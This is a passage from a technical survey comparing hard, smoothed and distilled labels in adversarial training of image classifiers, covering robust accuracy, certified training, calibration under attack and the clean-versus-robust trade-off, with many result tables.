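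Setting the gradient to zero gives the finite logit gap from the first section, zᵢ − zⱼ = ln(tᵢ/tⱼ). Melis and colleagues also show that the student classifies x′ correctly if the teacher classifies the clean image correctly and every student logit on x′ is within half the teacher's smallest margin of the teacher's own logit. Each student logit can be off by 1.7 if the teacher's cat logit leads by 3.4, but by only 0.2 if the lead is 0.4, so images with very soft labels leave little room for error.

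The equivalence also suggests why the perturbed images still matter. A label sets a target for the logits at only one image, not at the points around it. Goldblum and colleagues found that a student can gain some robustness from distillation on clean images alone. A ResNet-18 teacher with 44.46% accuracy under PGD produced a MobileNetV2 student with 38.21%, but a WideResNet teacher with 45.75% produced a student with only 5.46%. Melis and colleagues used AutoAttack to test distillation on clean images, with a seven-layer network as both teacher and student. At 8/255, the teacher scored 42.48% and the student 0.52%. When they used perturbed images with the same kind of label, the student scored 41.64%.

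### What can't a uniform label hold?

A teacher's label can indicate which classes resemble each other, as the first section's example showed, and how hard each image is. The made-up labels below are for two pictures of cats, shown with the logit gaps that training on each label favours. The remaining probability goes to the other seven classes.

| Label | Cat | Dog | Truck | Best gap, cat over dog | Best gap, cat over truck |
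|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing (α = 0.1), either picture | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Teacher, clear picture | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| Teacher, doubtful picture | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 3.9 |

Zi and colleagues replaced the robust teacher's labels in RSLAD with uniformly smoothed ones. At the best checkpoint, the student trained on the teacher's labels reached 51.49% AutoAttack accuracy, 3.6 points higher than with smoothed labels (47.88%), but its clean accuracy was 83.38%, 2.3 points lower (85.67%). The teacher's labels also almost eliminated robust overfitting. By the last checkpoint, AutoAttack accuracy had fallen only to 51.32% with them, compared with 43.92% with smoothed labels. Labels from a normally trained teacher did worse than smoothing.

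It is harder to tell whether class resemblance or image difficulty produces this gain. Maroto and colleagues favour resemblance as the explanation for their method's larger benefit on CIFAR-100, which has many similar classes. Distillation between two ResNet-18 networks raised AutoAttack accuracy there by 4.94 points, from 19.67% to 24.61%, compared with 0.67 points on CIFAR-10. But the 19.67% baseline is low, since Dong and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both reported almost 25% for hard labels on the same dataset and architecture. Distillation may therefore mainly have prevented robust overfitting.

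There is some evidence that information about each image's difficulty also helps. Maroto and colleagues report that distillation makes the student less confident on easy images and more confident on hard ones, including images that are difficult even to memorise with ordinary adversarial training. The earlier results on difficulty-based smoothing also support this, because those labels improved robustness without any information about which classes are alike.

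A direct test would keep the probability the teacher gives each image's true class and divide the rest equally among the other classes. If a student trained on these labels were as robust as one trained on the teacher's original labels, the class resemblances in the original labels would be unnecessary.

### Teaching more than the label

A teacher also contains information that a single label leaves out, such as how its prediction changes when the image changes. Lee, Cho and Kim add a term to the loss that compares these changes in the two networks:

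D( S(x + δ) − S(x − δ), T(x + δ) − T(x − δ) )

Here δ is the perturbation that the attack found, D is a measure of distance, and S and T are the networks' outputs. Adversarially trained networks are nearly linear over perturbations this small. In three robust teachers, a linear approximation missed only 1.2% to 1.6% of the output. Each difference is therefore close to twice the network's gradient multiplied by δ, so matching the differences aligns the gradients without calculating them.

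Adding this term to a version of AdaAD that also discounts unreliable teachers raised AutoAttack accuracy from 52.88% to 54.02% on CIFAR-10 and from 27.82% to 30.32% on CIFAR-100, while clean accuracy hardly changed.

The gradient-matching term also works with hard labels. On CIFAR-100, adding it to ordinary adversarial training gave 60.83% clean and 29.16% AutoAttack accuracy. This was more robust than any of the soft-label methods in the earlier comparison, although AdaAD had higher clean accuracy. A robust teacher can therefore be very useful even when its predictions never replace the hard label, so not all of the benefit of having a teacher comes from soft labels.

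The student's predictions can also help refine the teacher. *CARD* (2026) first distils a robust teacher into a small student, then finds perturbed inputs on which their predictions differ. It uses the frozen student's predictions on those inputs to refine the teacher, then trains the student further with the refined teacher.

### From robust to certified

A verifier is a program that can sometimes prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the predicted class. Networks from ordinary adversarial training are usually too hard to verify. When Melis and colleagues tried to verify their teachers, the verifier proved robustness for none of the first ten images within the 1,000-second limit.

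Certified training makes verification easier by adding a loss based on interval bounds. It replaces the image with a box that contains every allowed perturbation, and passes the box through the network. For a layer that multiplies its input by weights W and adds b, a box with centre μ and radius r becomes

centre: Wμ + b

radius: |W| r

The final box gives the lowest possible score for the true class and the highest possible score for each other class. The cross-entropy for these worst-case scores is at least as high as the loss from any real perturbation. PGD gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because it may miss the worst perturbation. An earlier method, MTL-IBP, takes a weighted average of the two losses and uses hard labels in both.

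Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, replaces the hard label in the PGD part with the teacher's label for the clean image:

(1 − α) · KL(T(x), S(x′)) + α · interval loss with the hard label

The teacher's label can't weaken the interval loss, because it appears only in the other term. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent. CC-DIST is a related method that distils the teacher's internal features instead of its predictions.

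| Dataset and budget | Hard label (MTL-IBP) | Teacher's label (AD-CERT) | Teacher's features (CC-DIST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.1 | 99.18 / 98.37 | 99.25 / 98.53 | – |
| Handwritten digits, 0.3 | 98.74 / 93.90 | 98.85 / 93.98 | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.21 / 65.08 | 81.55 / 64.60 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 55.13 / 35.52 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 40.06 / 28.19 | 43.78 / 27.88 |

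The teacher's label raises certified accuracy in all five settings, by 0.08 to 0.67 points. Gradient masking can't produce these gains, but differences in tuning might, because the hard-label figures come from a separate benchmark. SortNet, a network with a specialised architecture, remains well ahead on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 40.39%.

When Melis and colleagues ran AD-CERT and CC-DIST with the same teacher and settings, AD-CERT's certified accuracy was 5.40 points higher on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. However, CC-DIST scored 59.80% in this comparison and 64.60% in its own paper, so much of the gap probably comes from the choice of teacher or from settings that suit AD-CERT. Adding RSLAD's clean-image term to AD-CERT lowered certified accuracy by 0.4 to 0.8 points.

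Certification still reduces accuracy by far more than the soft label recovers. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the teacher had 73.55% clean accuracy and 41.99% under AutoAttack, while its certified student had 53.69% and 36.69%. The gap was smaller on Tiny ImageNet, the largest of the three datasets, where the student lost 6.72 points of clean accuracy and 2.02 points under AutoAttack. However, the perturbation budget there was only 1/255.

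## Do soft labels make confidence more reliable under attack?

Robust accuracy depends only on which class ranks first, but people also use the predicted probability, for example to decide which images a person should check. Soft labels lower a network's confidence, and in ordinary training, label smoothing usually improves calibration on clean images. Much less is known about calibration on attacked images, because very few studies have measured it while changing only the labels.

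### Lower, better calibrated or better ordered?

Confidence is the probability that a network gives its top class. Papers call it more reliable in three senses that are easy to confuse. It may be lower. It may be better calibrated, so that about 70% of the answers given with confidence 0.7 are right. Or it may be lower on wrong answers than on right ones, which a system needs if it rejects doubtful inputs.

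The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts the images into bins by confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of images:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

AUC is a common measure of how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than random.

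Suppose three networks classify the same 100 images and give the same answers. Each network gets 54 of 60 clear images right (90%) and 24 of 40 blurry ones (60%). The networks differ only in their confidence.

| Network | Confidence, clear images | Confidence, blurry images | ECE | AUC | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
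| C | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

Network B has lower confidence everywhere, which raises its calibration error to 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16 but doesn't change the ordering. Network C is perfectly calibrated, since 78% of its answers are right, but its confidence doesn't help identify the errors.

The last column matters because some papers define overconfidence as the average confidence on wrong answers. By that definition, B is less overconfident than A, although A's confidence is exactly right.

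### Smoothing in ordinary training

The claim that smoothing calibrates a network goes back to Müller and colleagues, who measured expected calibration error (ECE) for ordinary networks on unperturbed data. They compared smoothing with temperature scaling, which trains on hard labels and then divides the logits by a suitable temperature.

| Task | Hard labels | Hard labels, temperature scaling | Smoothed labels |
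|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.150 | 0.021 (T = 1.9) | 0.024 (α = 0.05) |
| ImageNet | 0.071 | 0.022 (T = 1.4) | 0.035 (α = 0.1) |
| English–German translation | 0.056 | 0.018 (T = 1.13) | 0.019 (α = 0.1) |

Smoothing removes much of the calibration error in all three tasks, but temperature scaling removes slightly more and doesn't require retraining. These networks started out overconfident, so lowering their confidence brought it closer to their accuracy. Also applying temperature scaling to the smoothed translation model made its calibration worse. The benefit therefore depends on how overconfident the network was initially, which adversarial training changes.

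### How confident are robust networks?

In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with normally trained networks of the same architectures. They recorded each network's average confidence in its right and wrong answers, on clean images and on images attacked with PGD or Square Attack.

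On CIFAR-10, the normal networks were highly confident in almost every prediction, and under PGD they were more confident when wrong than when right. The robust networks were less confident overall, and their confidence stayed lower on errors. The table gives AUCs for two of the architectures.

| Network | Clean | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small ResNet, normal | 0.896 | 0.094 | 0.835 |
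| Small ResNet, robust | 0.852 | 0.959 | 0.973 |
| WideResNet, normal | 0.933 | 0.278 | 0.908 |
| WideResNet, robust | 0.885 | 0.964 | 0.982 |

On clean images, confidence separates errors from correct predictions slightly better in the normal networks than in the robust ones. Under attack, it does so far better in the robust networks, but two features of the test exaggerate the difference. AutoAttack reduces the normal networks to 0% accuracy, so PGD probably leaves them few correct predictions to compare with their errors. Grabinski and colleagues describe Square Attack as changing the image until the predicted class flips. Confidence in the wrong class will then be low because the image has only just crossed into it.

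Lower confidence didn't always improve how well confidence ranked correct predictions above wrong ones. Two unusual designs, one of which rescales the network's features and weights to a fixed length, had very low confidence with or without adversarial training. They were underconfident in their correct predictions and comparatively confident in their wrong ones.

The calibration figures are harder to trust. Grabinski and colleagues report an average ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images of 0.67 for normal networks and 0.19 for robust ones. Most of the normal networks classify 85% to 96% of clean images correctly, so if they are confident in nearly every answer, the average gap between their confidence and accuracy can't be 67 percentage points. The printed ECE formula has an adjustable exponent, and a high value would give most weight to the bins with the largest gaps, which may explain the 0.67.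 They say that robust networks are consistently less overconfident but not always better calibrated, especially on clean images.

A larger study, *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), found no calibration benefit on clean images. It compared 11 ImageNet networks with adversarially trained versions. Calibration error, measured by combining ECE with a variant of it, was 0.0056 for the original networks and 0.0068 for the adversarially trained ones, but the evidence for a difference is weak (p < 0.2). Across 326 networks, robustness and calibration error had no significant correlation. These results are compatible with robust networks being less confident, because ECE also counts underconfidence as an error.

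Neither study isolates the effect of labels. The RobustBench comparison is between kinds of training, and the robust networks also differ from their normal counterparts in training data and other settings.

### More smoothing for vulnerable images

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, used attacks to decide how much to smooth each image's label. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on normally trained networks to find the smallest perturbation that changed each prediction. They then ranked the test images by the size of that perturbation and split them into ten equal groups.

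Accuracy and confidence were both lowest for the most vulnerable images, but confidence exceeded accuracy in every group. The gap was generally widest for vulnerable images and almost zero for the most robust ones. On ImageNet, however, the most vulnerable group was relatively well calibrated.

Their method, adaptive smoothing by vulnerability, splits the training images into ten groups in the same way and gives each group its own smoothing strength. They don't group images by training confidence because a network soon becomes almost 100% confident in all its training images. Training uses only clean images and starts with hard labels. After each epoch, the method adjusts each group's strength with the same kind of feedback rule as AutoLabel, a later method by the same researchers. The rule lowers the true class's probability in a group's labels when the network's confidence exceeds its accuracy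 on held-out images of similar vulnerability, and raises it when the network is underconfident.

The next table gives ECE in per cent. The first column is for a WideResNet. The last two are for smaller or deeper ResNets and show averages over corruptions such as noise, blur and bad weather.

| Labels | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 2.49 | 16.7 | 10.7 |
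| Uniform smoothing | 1.07 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| One strength for all images, learned from held-out data | 1.23 | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| Learned strength for each vulnerability group | 0.64 | 6.4 | 6.9 |

Learning a single smoothing strength for all images works about as well as choosing it by hand, so most of the improvement comes from treating vulnerable images differently. The improvement is larger on corrupted images than on clean ones. Qin and colleagues explain that vulnerable images tend to be outliers, so a network that learns to be unsure about them is also less sure about unfamiliar inputs.

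Simpler methods are competitive, though. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, temperature scaling had an ECE of 14.0%, compared with 16.3% for uniform smoothing and 14.2% for vulnerability-based smoothing with rankings computed once in advance. Recomputing the rankings during training lowered the vulnerability-based result to 13.2% but required far more computation. On corrupted ImageNet, averaging the predictions of five hard-label networks gave an ECE of 4.2%, better than any single network. Smoothing tuned to the average prediction lowered it only to 4.0%.

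The same experiments included confidence-calibrated adversarial training, whose labels approach a uniform distribution as the perturbation grows. Its ECE on clean images was 2.37% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it was 7.95%, higher than the 6.11% with hard labels. Training a network to give less confident predictions near the edge of the perturbation budget evidently doesn't calibrate it on clean images.

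Qin and colleagues train on clean images, use attacks only to rank them, and measure calibration on clean and corrupted images. Despite the paper's title, these results don't directly show how reliable confidence is under attack, because attacks, unlike corruptions, are chosen to mislead a particular network.

### Can a robust network be too unsure?

If an adversarially trained network is already underconfident, more smoothing will make its calibration worse, as it did for network B. Underconfidence leads people to review cases that the network got right, and in certified defences like SmoothMix it shrinks the radius within which the prediction is guaranteed not to change.

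The answer differs between clean and attacked images because networks are much less accurate under attack. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy. The small hard-label network of Pang and colleagues classified 82.52% of clean images correctly and 48.51% under AutoAttack. If its average confidence were the same on both, its ECE would be at least 17 points on one of them. At an average confidence of 65%, the network would be about 18 points underconfident on clean images and 16 points overconfident on attacked ones. Lowering that confidence by ten points would improve calibration under attack and worsen it on clean images.

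Real networks may come close to this case. Wu and colleagues found that ten-step PGD barely changed a robust network's predicted distribution. Uniform smoothing can lower average confidence, but it doesn't train the network to be less confident on perturbed images than on clean ones. Labels that depend on the perturbation, or that come from a teacher's predictions on the perturbed image, could at least train the network to do this.

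In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, robust teachers' soft labels were much less certain than their accuracy justified. Even among the images where their predictions were most spread out, the teachers classified over 94% of transferred adversarial examples correctly. But teachers usually label images they have trained on, so they might not be underconfident on new images.

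*Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) argues that ordinary adversarial training can't be expected to fix this, because it concentrates on confident errors. The paper's attack instead looks for a small change to an image that sharply lowers the network's confidence while leaving its answer correct. In one example, a well-trained network still gave the right class, but with only 2.3% confidence. The paper proposes training on such images as well.

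*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) warns that extremely low confidence also interferes with measuring robustness in text classifiers. One deliberately underconfident model in the paper had an average confidence of 50.00007% on clean texts.

### Calibration on attacked images

No published study seems to compare hard, smoothed and distilled labels for calibration under attack while holding the network, training and attacks fixed. The closest, *Soften to Defend* by Yu, Li and colleagues, compares hard and self-refined labels under ten-step PGD and Square Attack. The refined labels do better, but the comparison doesn't include smoothed ones. The paper also shows that the network grows more confident in both its wrong and right answers as adversarial training continues. Refined labels might therefore improve calibration mainly by preventing this late overfitting,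 which early stopping would also do.

Recent work has measured confidence under strong attacks more carefully, but for other purposes. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports ECE for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, under AutoAttack at a budget of 2/255. The paper's training method has the highest robust accuracy and a lower ECE than earlier methods, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

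The best controlled evidence concerns whether confidence ranks correct predictions above wrong ones. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) trained seven kinds of robust network three times each, with the same architectures, data augmentation and training budget. They evaluated each network as a system that can reject images when its confidence is low. Their main measure is the share of all images that the network accepts but misclassifies, averaged over acceptance rates from 0% to 100%, so lower is better.

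This measure depends on accuracy as well as on how confidence ranks the answers. If a share e of the answers is wrong, the score is e/2 when confidence is uninformative and e²/2 when every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. The last two columns below use these formulas. The other figures are for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with basic augmentation, all in per cent.

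| Training | Accuracy | Measured score | Perfect ordering | Uninformative confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, hard labels | 51.63 | 12.32 | 11.7 | 24.2 |
| TRADES | 52.92 | 12.82 | 11.1 | 23.5 |
| IKL-AT | 56.18 | 11.27 | 9.6 | 21.9 |
| EV-AT | 55.38 | 10.70 | 10.0 | 22.3 |

TRADES is more accurate than training with hard labels but has a worse score, so its confidence must be worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Because TRADES in effect uses the network's own clean prediction as a soft label for the perturbed image, this comparison is the closest thing to a controlled test of labels. IKL-AT also pulls clean and perturbed predictions together, and its ranking falls short of perfect by a similar amount.

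But matching the two predictions can't be the whole cause, because EV-AT, the method Sournac and colleagues propose, also matches them and stays close to perfect ordering. Its network outputs an amount of evidence for each class instead of logits, and training keeps those amounts similar on clean and perturbed images. EV-AT also perturbs the network's weights during training. Without that step, and with another kind of augmentation, its score averaged 8.21 over clean and attacked images, slightly worse than the 7.93 for plain PGD training with hard labels.

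Sournac and colleagues' scores are too good to support their conclusion that, for existing methods, uncertainty stops separating right from wrong answers under attack. All the scores are much closer to the score for perfect ordering than to the score for useless confidence. Still, keeping errors to 5% of accepted images under AutoAttack meant rejecting most images. TRADES with weight perturbation could accept only 26% and IKL-AT only 23%.

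AutoAttack tries to change the predicted class, so it may miss perturbations that do more harm to confidence. The attacks in *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) raise or lower a network's confidence without changing its predicted class, and they need few queries. They leave robust accuracy unchanged but can make ECE very large. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) describes an adversarially trained digit classifier that was robust to standard attacks but did worse against perturbations aimed at the entropy of its predictions. A network trained on soft labels could therefore look well calibrated under PGD or AutoAttack but still give misleading confidence under an attack that targets confidence.

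## Which labels give the better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy?

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, so a label that makes a network more robust may do so only by making it less accurate on ordinary images. In most direct comparisons, labels made from a network's predictions do better than uniform smoothing, though not always on both clean and robust accuracy. Labels from normally trained teachers can recover a lot of clean accuracy, but the largest gains come with a drop of several points in robust accuracy.

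### When is one trade-off better than another?

Suppose TRADES with hard labels gives 84% clean and 50% robust accuracy. A method that reaches 85% and 51% is better on both measures, but one that reaches 87% and 48% may only have moved along the trade-off. A researcher can check by lowering the weight on TRADES's robustness penalty, which usually raises clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy, until TRADES also reaches 87% clean accuracy. If its robust accuracy is then 46%, the new method is two points better, whereas if it is 48%, the new method is no improvement at that clean accuracy.

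The choice between 84/50 and 87/48 depends on how common attacks are. If attackers perturb a share s of the images, overall accuracy is

(1 − s) × clean accuracy + s × robust accuracy

The 87/48 network is three points more accurate on clean images and two points less accurate on attacked ones, so it makes fewer mistakes when s is below 3/5. Where a single successful attack could do serious harm, robust accuracy matters much more than this formula implies.

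Some papers combine clean accuracy a and robust accuracy b into their harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b). This also weights the two accuracies against each other, though less explicitly. At 84% clean and 50% robust accuracy, one extra point of robust accuracy raises the harmonic mean about 2.8 times as much as one extra point of clean accuracy, since (84/50)² ≈ 2.8.

Wu and colleagues ran the check described above by varying the weight of the TRADES penalty, and found a better trade-off with their self-distilled labels than with hard ones. At the usual weight, their labels improved both the clean and robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 at its best checkpoint on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 82.95% to 83.40% and AutoAttack accuracy from 50.10% to 51.02%. On Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy rose from 48.49% to 51.82% and AutoAttack accuracy from 17.35% to 19.17%.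 At the last checkpoint on CIFAR-100, however, the labels lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points while raising robust accuracy by 1.4.

### What makes a comparison fair?

Comparisons between labels should use the same networks, training data, perturbation budget and test attack. The perturbation budget used in training can alone change clean accuracy more than most labels do. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) tests ReBAT, a method designed to improve this trade-off, with and without larger perturbations of 10/255 late in training. The larger perturbations cut clean accuracy from 82.09% to 77.57% and raised AutoAttack accuracy only from 50.72% to 50.91%.

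A paper should report clean and robust accuracy from the same checkpoint, for both the best checkpoint and the last. In Li's tests, smoothing raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.7 points at the best checkpoint and by 4.4 at the last. Clean accuracy kept rising after robust accuracy had peaked, so no single checkpoint had the highest value of both.

Results that include weight averaging should be listed separately from those for labels alone. In a comparison on CIFAR-100, Wu and colleagues report 57.36% clean and 28.50% AutoAttack accuracy for their method, against 57.74% and 26.70% for RSLAD, which uses a separate robust teacher. But their figures match the version that also averages the weights and perturbs them adversarially during training. With their labels alone, the network scored 56.10% and 26.87%, which reduces the lead in robustness from 1.80 points to 0.17, and clean accuracy is still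 lower than RSLAD's.

The comparison should also include the training of teachers and any other preparation. When Wu and colleagues started from a network that was already adversarially trained, clean accuracy rose from 82.41% to 83.66% and robust accuracy fell from 50.38% to 50.11%. This is a good trade-off, but it requires a second training run, and hard labels might also benefit from one.

### Smoothing and distillation side by side

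Three papers test smoothing and some form of distillation on the same network. Li compares uniform smoothing with two kinds of self-distillation. *Training Deep Neural Networks with Virtual Smoothing Classes* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares smoothing with distillation from a larger robust teacher. Lee and colleagues compare their difficulty-based smoothing, which gives softer labels to images the network often misclassifies, with several methods that use predictions as labels.

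All figures in the table are percentages. Li measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, Zhou and colleagues with an extended AutoAttack, and Lee and colleagues with adaptive AutoAttack. Cells with two figures give results for the best and last checkpoints, in that order.

| Study, network and dataset | Labels | Clean | Robust | Separate teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Hard | 80.7 / 82.4 | 47.7 / 40.2 | 0 |
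| | Uniform smoothing, α = 0.2 | 82.2 / 84.3 | 48.4 / 44.6 | 0 |
| | Temporal ensembling | 82.4 / 82.8 | 50.6 / 49.6 | 0 |
| | Self-guided refinement | 82.9 / 83.0 | 51.2 / 50.2 | 0 |
| Zhou and colleagues, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Hard | 84.24 | 48.87 | 0 |
| | Uniform smoothing, α = 0.6 | 84.38 | 49.66 | 0 |
| | Robust teacher | 84.81 | 49.25 | 1 |
| Zhou and colleagues, ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Hard | 58.08 | 25.77 | 0 |
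| | Uniform smoothing, α = 0.8 | 58.90 | 26.50 | 0 |
| | Robust teacher | 59.45 | 26.76 | 1 |
| Lee and colleagues, WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | Hard | 87.19 | 51.80 | 0 |
| | Uniform smoothing | 86.96 | 51.99 | 0 |
| | Self-adaptive training | 86.94 | 52.94 | 0 |
| | Temporal ensembling | 85.83 | 52.84 | 0 |
| | Distillation with weight averaging | 88.28 | 53.49 | 2 |
| | Difficulty-based smoothing | 86.17 | 53.98 | 0 |
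| | Difficulty-based smoothing with weight averaging | 87.14 | 55.91 | 0 |

In Li's tests, both kinds of self-distillation beat uniform smoothing on both clean and robust accuracy at the best checkpoint. At the last checkpoint, smoothing has the highest clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy is at least five points lower. The differences are smaller in Zhou and colleagues' results. On CIFAR-100, the robust teacher's labels are slightly better than smoothing on both measures. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy is 0.43 points higher with the teacher's labels and robust accuracy is 0.41 points lower, which is too little benefit to justify an extra WRN-34-10 teacher. The students also trained for 200 epochs, compared with 160 in the paper's ordinary adversarial training.

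Zi and colleagues found that a robust teacher's labels gave more robustness than smoothed labels but lower clean accuracy. None of these comparisons shows uniform smoothing beating a robust teacher's labels on both clean and robust accuracy.

Li also lists distillation from a pretrained teacher, at 82.9% clean and 49.1% AutoAttack accuracy. I left that row out because it seems to combine two experiments by Dong and colleagues. Its clean figures match their results with a fixed temperature and mixing weight, while its robust figures match their results with automatic settings, which gave 84.26% clean accuracy.

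Smoothing is one extreme of Wu and colleagues' self-distillation method, because a teacher's prediction becomes uniform as the temperature approaches infinity. In a grid of settings, clean accuracy was highest at a temperature of 3 with a fairly low weight on the teacher, while robustness benefited from a larger weight. Both results suggest that it is useful to keep some of the teacher's information about which classes resemble each other, although the differences are hard to judge because the grid is presented as a heat map.

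### How much credit do the labels deserve?

In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, weight averaging affects the trade-off between distillation and difficulty-based smoothing. Distillation with weight averaging has 2.11 points more clean accuracy and 0.49 points less robust accuracy than smoothing without it. When both methods use averaging, smoothing has 2.42 points more robust accuracy and 1.14 points less clean accuracy. By the formula above, distillation then makes fewer mistakes if attackers perturb less than about 32% of the images.

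Weight averaging adds 1.93 points of robustness to difficulty-based smoothing. The distilled network, which also has averaged weights, is only 1.69 points more robust than the hard-label network. Its soft labels may therefore have contributed nothing to robustness, but confirming this would require a result for distillation without averaging. The distilled network's higher clean accuracy could come from the labels, since the original method uses a normally trained teacher as well as a robust one.

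The training schedules may differ too. Lee and colleagues say they trained for 200 epochs in this comparison, but the hard-label figures are identical to those from their 110-epoch experiment. In that shorter experiment, difficulty-based smoothing had 87.13% clean accuracy with almost the same robustness. Much of its apparent loss of clean accuracy therefore seems to come from the longer schedule.

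Wu and colleagues' test is stricter because it adds self-distilled labels to networks that already have averaged and adversarially perturbed weights. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy, in per cent.

| Network and dataset | Hard labels | Self-distilled labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.91 / 50.72 | 83.26 / 51.18 | +0.35 / +0.46 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 59.06 / 27.36 | 57.36 / 28.50 | −1.70 / +1.14 |
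| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 48.61 / 19.58 | 48.27 / 20.12 | −0.34 / +0.54 |
| WRN-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 87.42 / 55.01 | 86.11 / 55.26 | −1.31 / +0.25 |
| WRN-34-10, CIFAR-100 | 63.11 / 30.73 | 62.21 / 31.60 | −0.90 / +0.87 |
| WRN-34-10, Tiny ImageNet | 53.35 / 23.22 | 51.44 / 23.33 | −1.91 / +0.11 |

The labels raise robust accuracy in every row but lower clean accuracy in all except the first. On the large network, they lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.31 points and raised robust accuracy by only 0.25 points. With hard labels, the two weight methods had already raised that network's clean accuracy from 85.15% and its robust accuracy from 52.12%, each by more than two points. However, adversarial weight perturbation lengthened training by about 13%, much more than the labels did.

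### Does smoothing fail because it erases resemblances?

Uniform smoothing may stop a network from learning that cats look more like dogs than like trucks. Zhou and colleagues test a label that avoids this. They add virtual classes, as many as there are real ones, and give them the probability taken from the true class. With ten real classes and α = 0.3, the labels for a cat are:

| Label | Cat | Dog | Truck | Each of the ten virtual classes |
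|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform smoothing | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – |
| Virtual smoothing | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |

After training, the classifier drops the virtual classes and applies the softmax only to the real ones, so it can still give cat a probability near 1.

By the gradient formula from the first section, the best gap between the cat logit and each virtual logit under virtual smoothing is ln(0.70/0.03), or about 3.1. Dog and truck have a target of zero, so training keeps pushing both logits down, as it does with hard labels, without forcing them to be equal. The label contains no information about which classes resemble each other, but it leaves the network free to learn some.

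If smoothing's main weakness were that it erases resemblances between classes, virtual labels should do much better, especially on CIFAR-100, where many classes look alike. The table shows clean and robust accuracy for WRN-34-10 at the best strength Zhou and colleagues found for each kind of label.

| Dataset | Hard | Uniform smoothing | Virtual smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.42 / 51.88 | 87.16 / 52.79 | 87.37 / 53.16 |
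| CIFAR-100 | 62.85 / 28.13 | 62.21 / 28.68 | 62.50 / 29.00 |

Virtual smoothing scores higher than uniform smoothing on every measure on both datasets, but always by less than 0.4 points, and its advantage in robustness is no larger on CIFAR-100 than on the other dataset. Erasing resemblances between classes therefore seems to do little harm when a network learns directly from smoothed labels.

These robust accuracies come from a modified AutoAttack. The standard version targets nine classes, which are all the wrong classes in a ten-class network. A network with ten virtual classes has nineteen possible targets, and targeting a virtual class is wasted effort because the classifier never predicts one. Zhou and colleagues therefore attack all nineteen. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the robust accuracy of the virtual-smoothing network from 54.72% to 53.16%, and that of a version with TRADES and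 weight perturbation from 60.68% to 57.34%. Attacking only the ten real logits would be another useful check.

The erased information matters more when the smoothed network is used as a teacher. Zhou and colleagues trained robust teachers on each kind of label, then trained students on the teachers' predictions.

| Student and dataset | Hard-label teacher | Uniformly smoothed teacher | Virtually smoothed teacher |
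|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 82.70 / 48.77 | 82.07 / 49.37 | 82.33 / 49.79 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | 55.72 / 26.37 | 52.79 / 25.83 | 56.29 / 26.68 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 84.81 / 49.25 | 84.23 / 49.69 | 84.56 / 49.90 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 59.45 / 26.76 | 58.08 / 27.39 | 59.22 / 27.52 |

A uniformly smoothed teacher gives the student lower clean accuracy than a hard-label teacher in all four rows, by up to 2.93 points, but higher robustness in three of them. Students of virtually smoothed teachers have higher clean and robust accuracy than students of uniformly smoothed ones in every row. The gap in clean accuracy is wider on CIFAR-100, as one would expect if a student relies on its teacher for information about similar classes. However, the MobileNetV2 student on CIFAR-100 had higher clean accuracy (57.15%) and lower robustness (25.48%) without a teacher.

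### Can a normally trained network restore clean accuracy?

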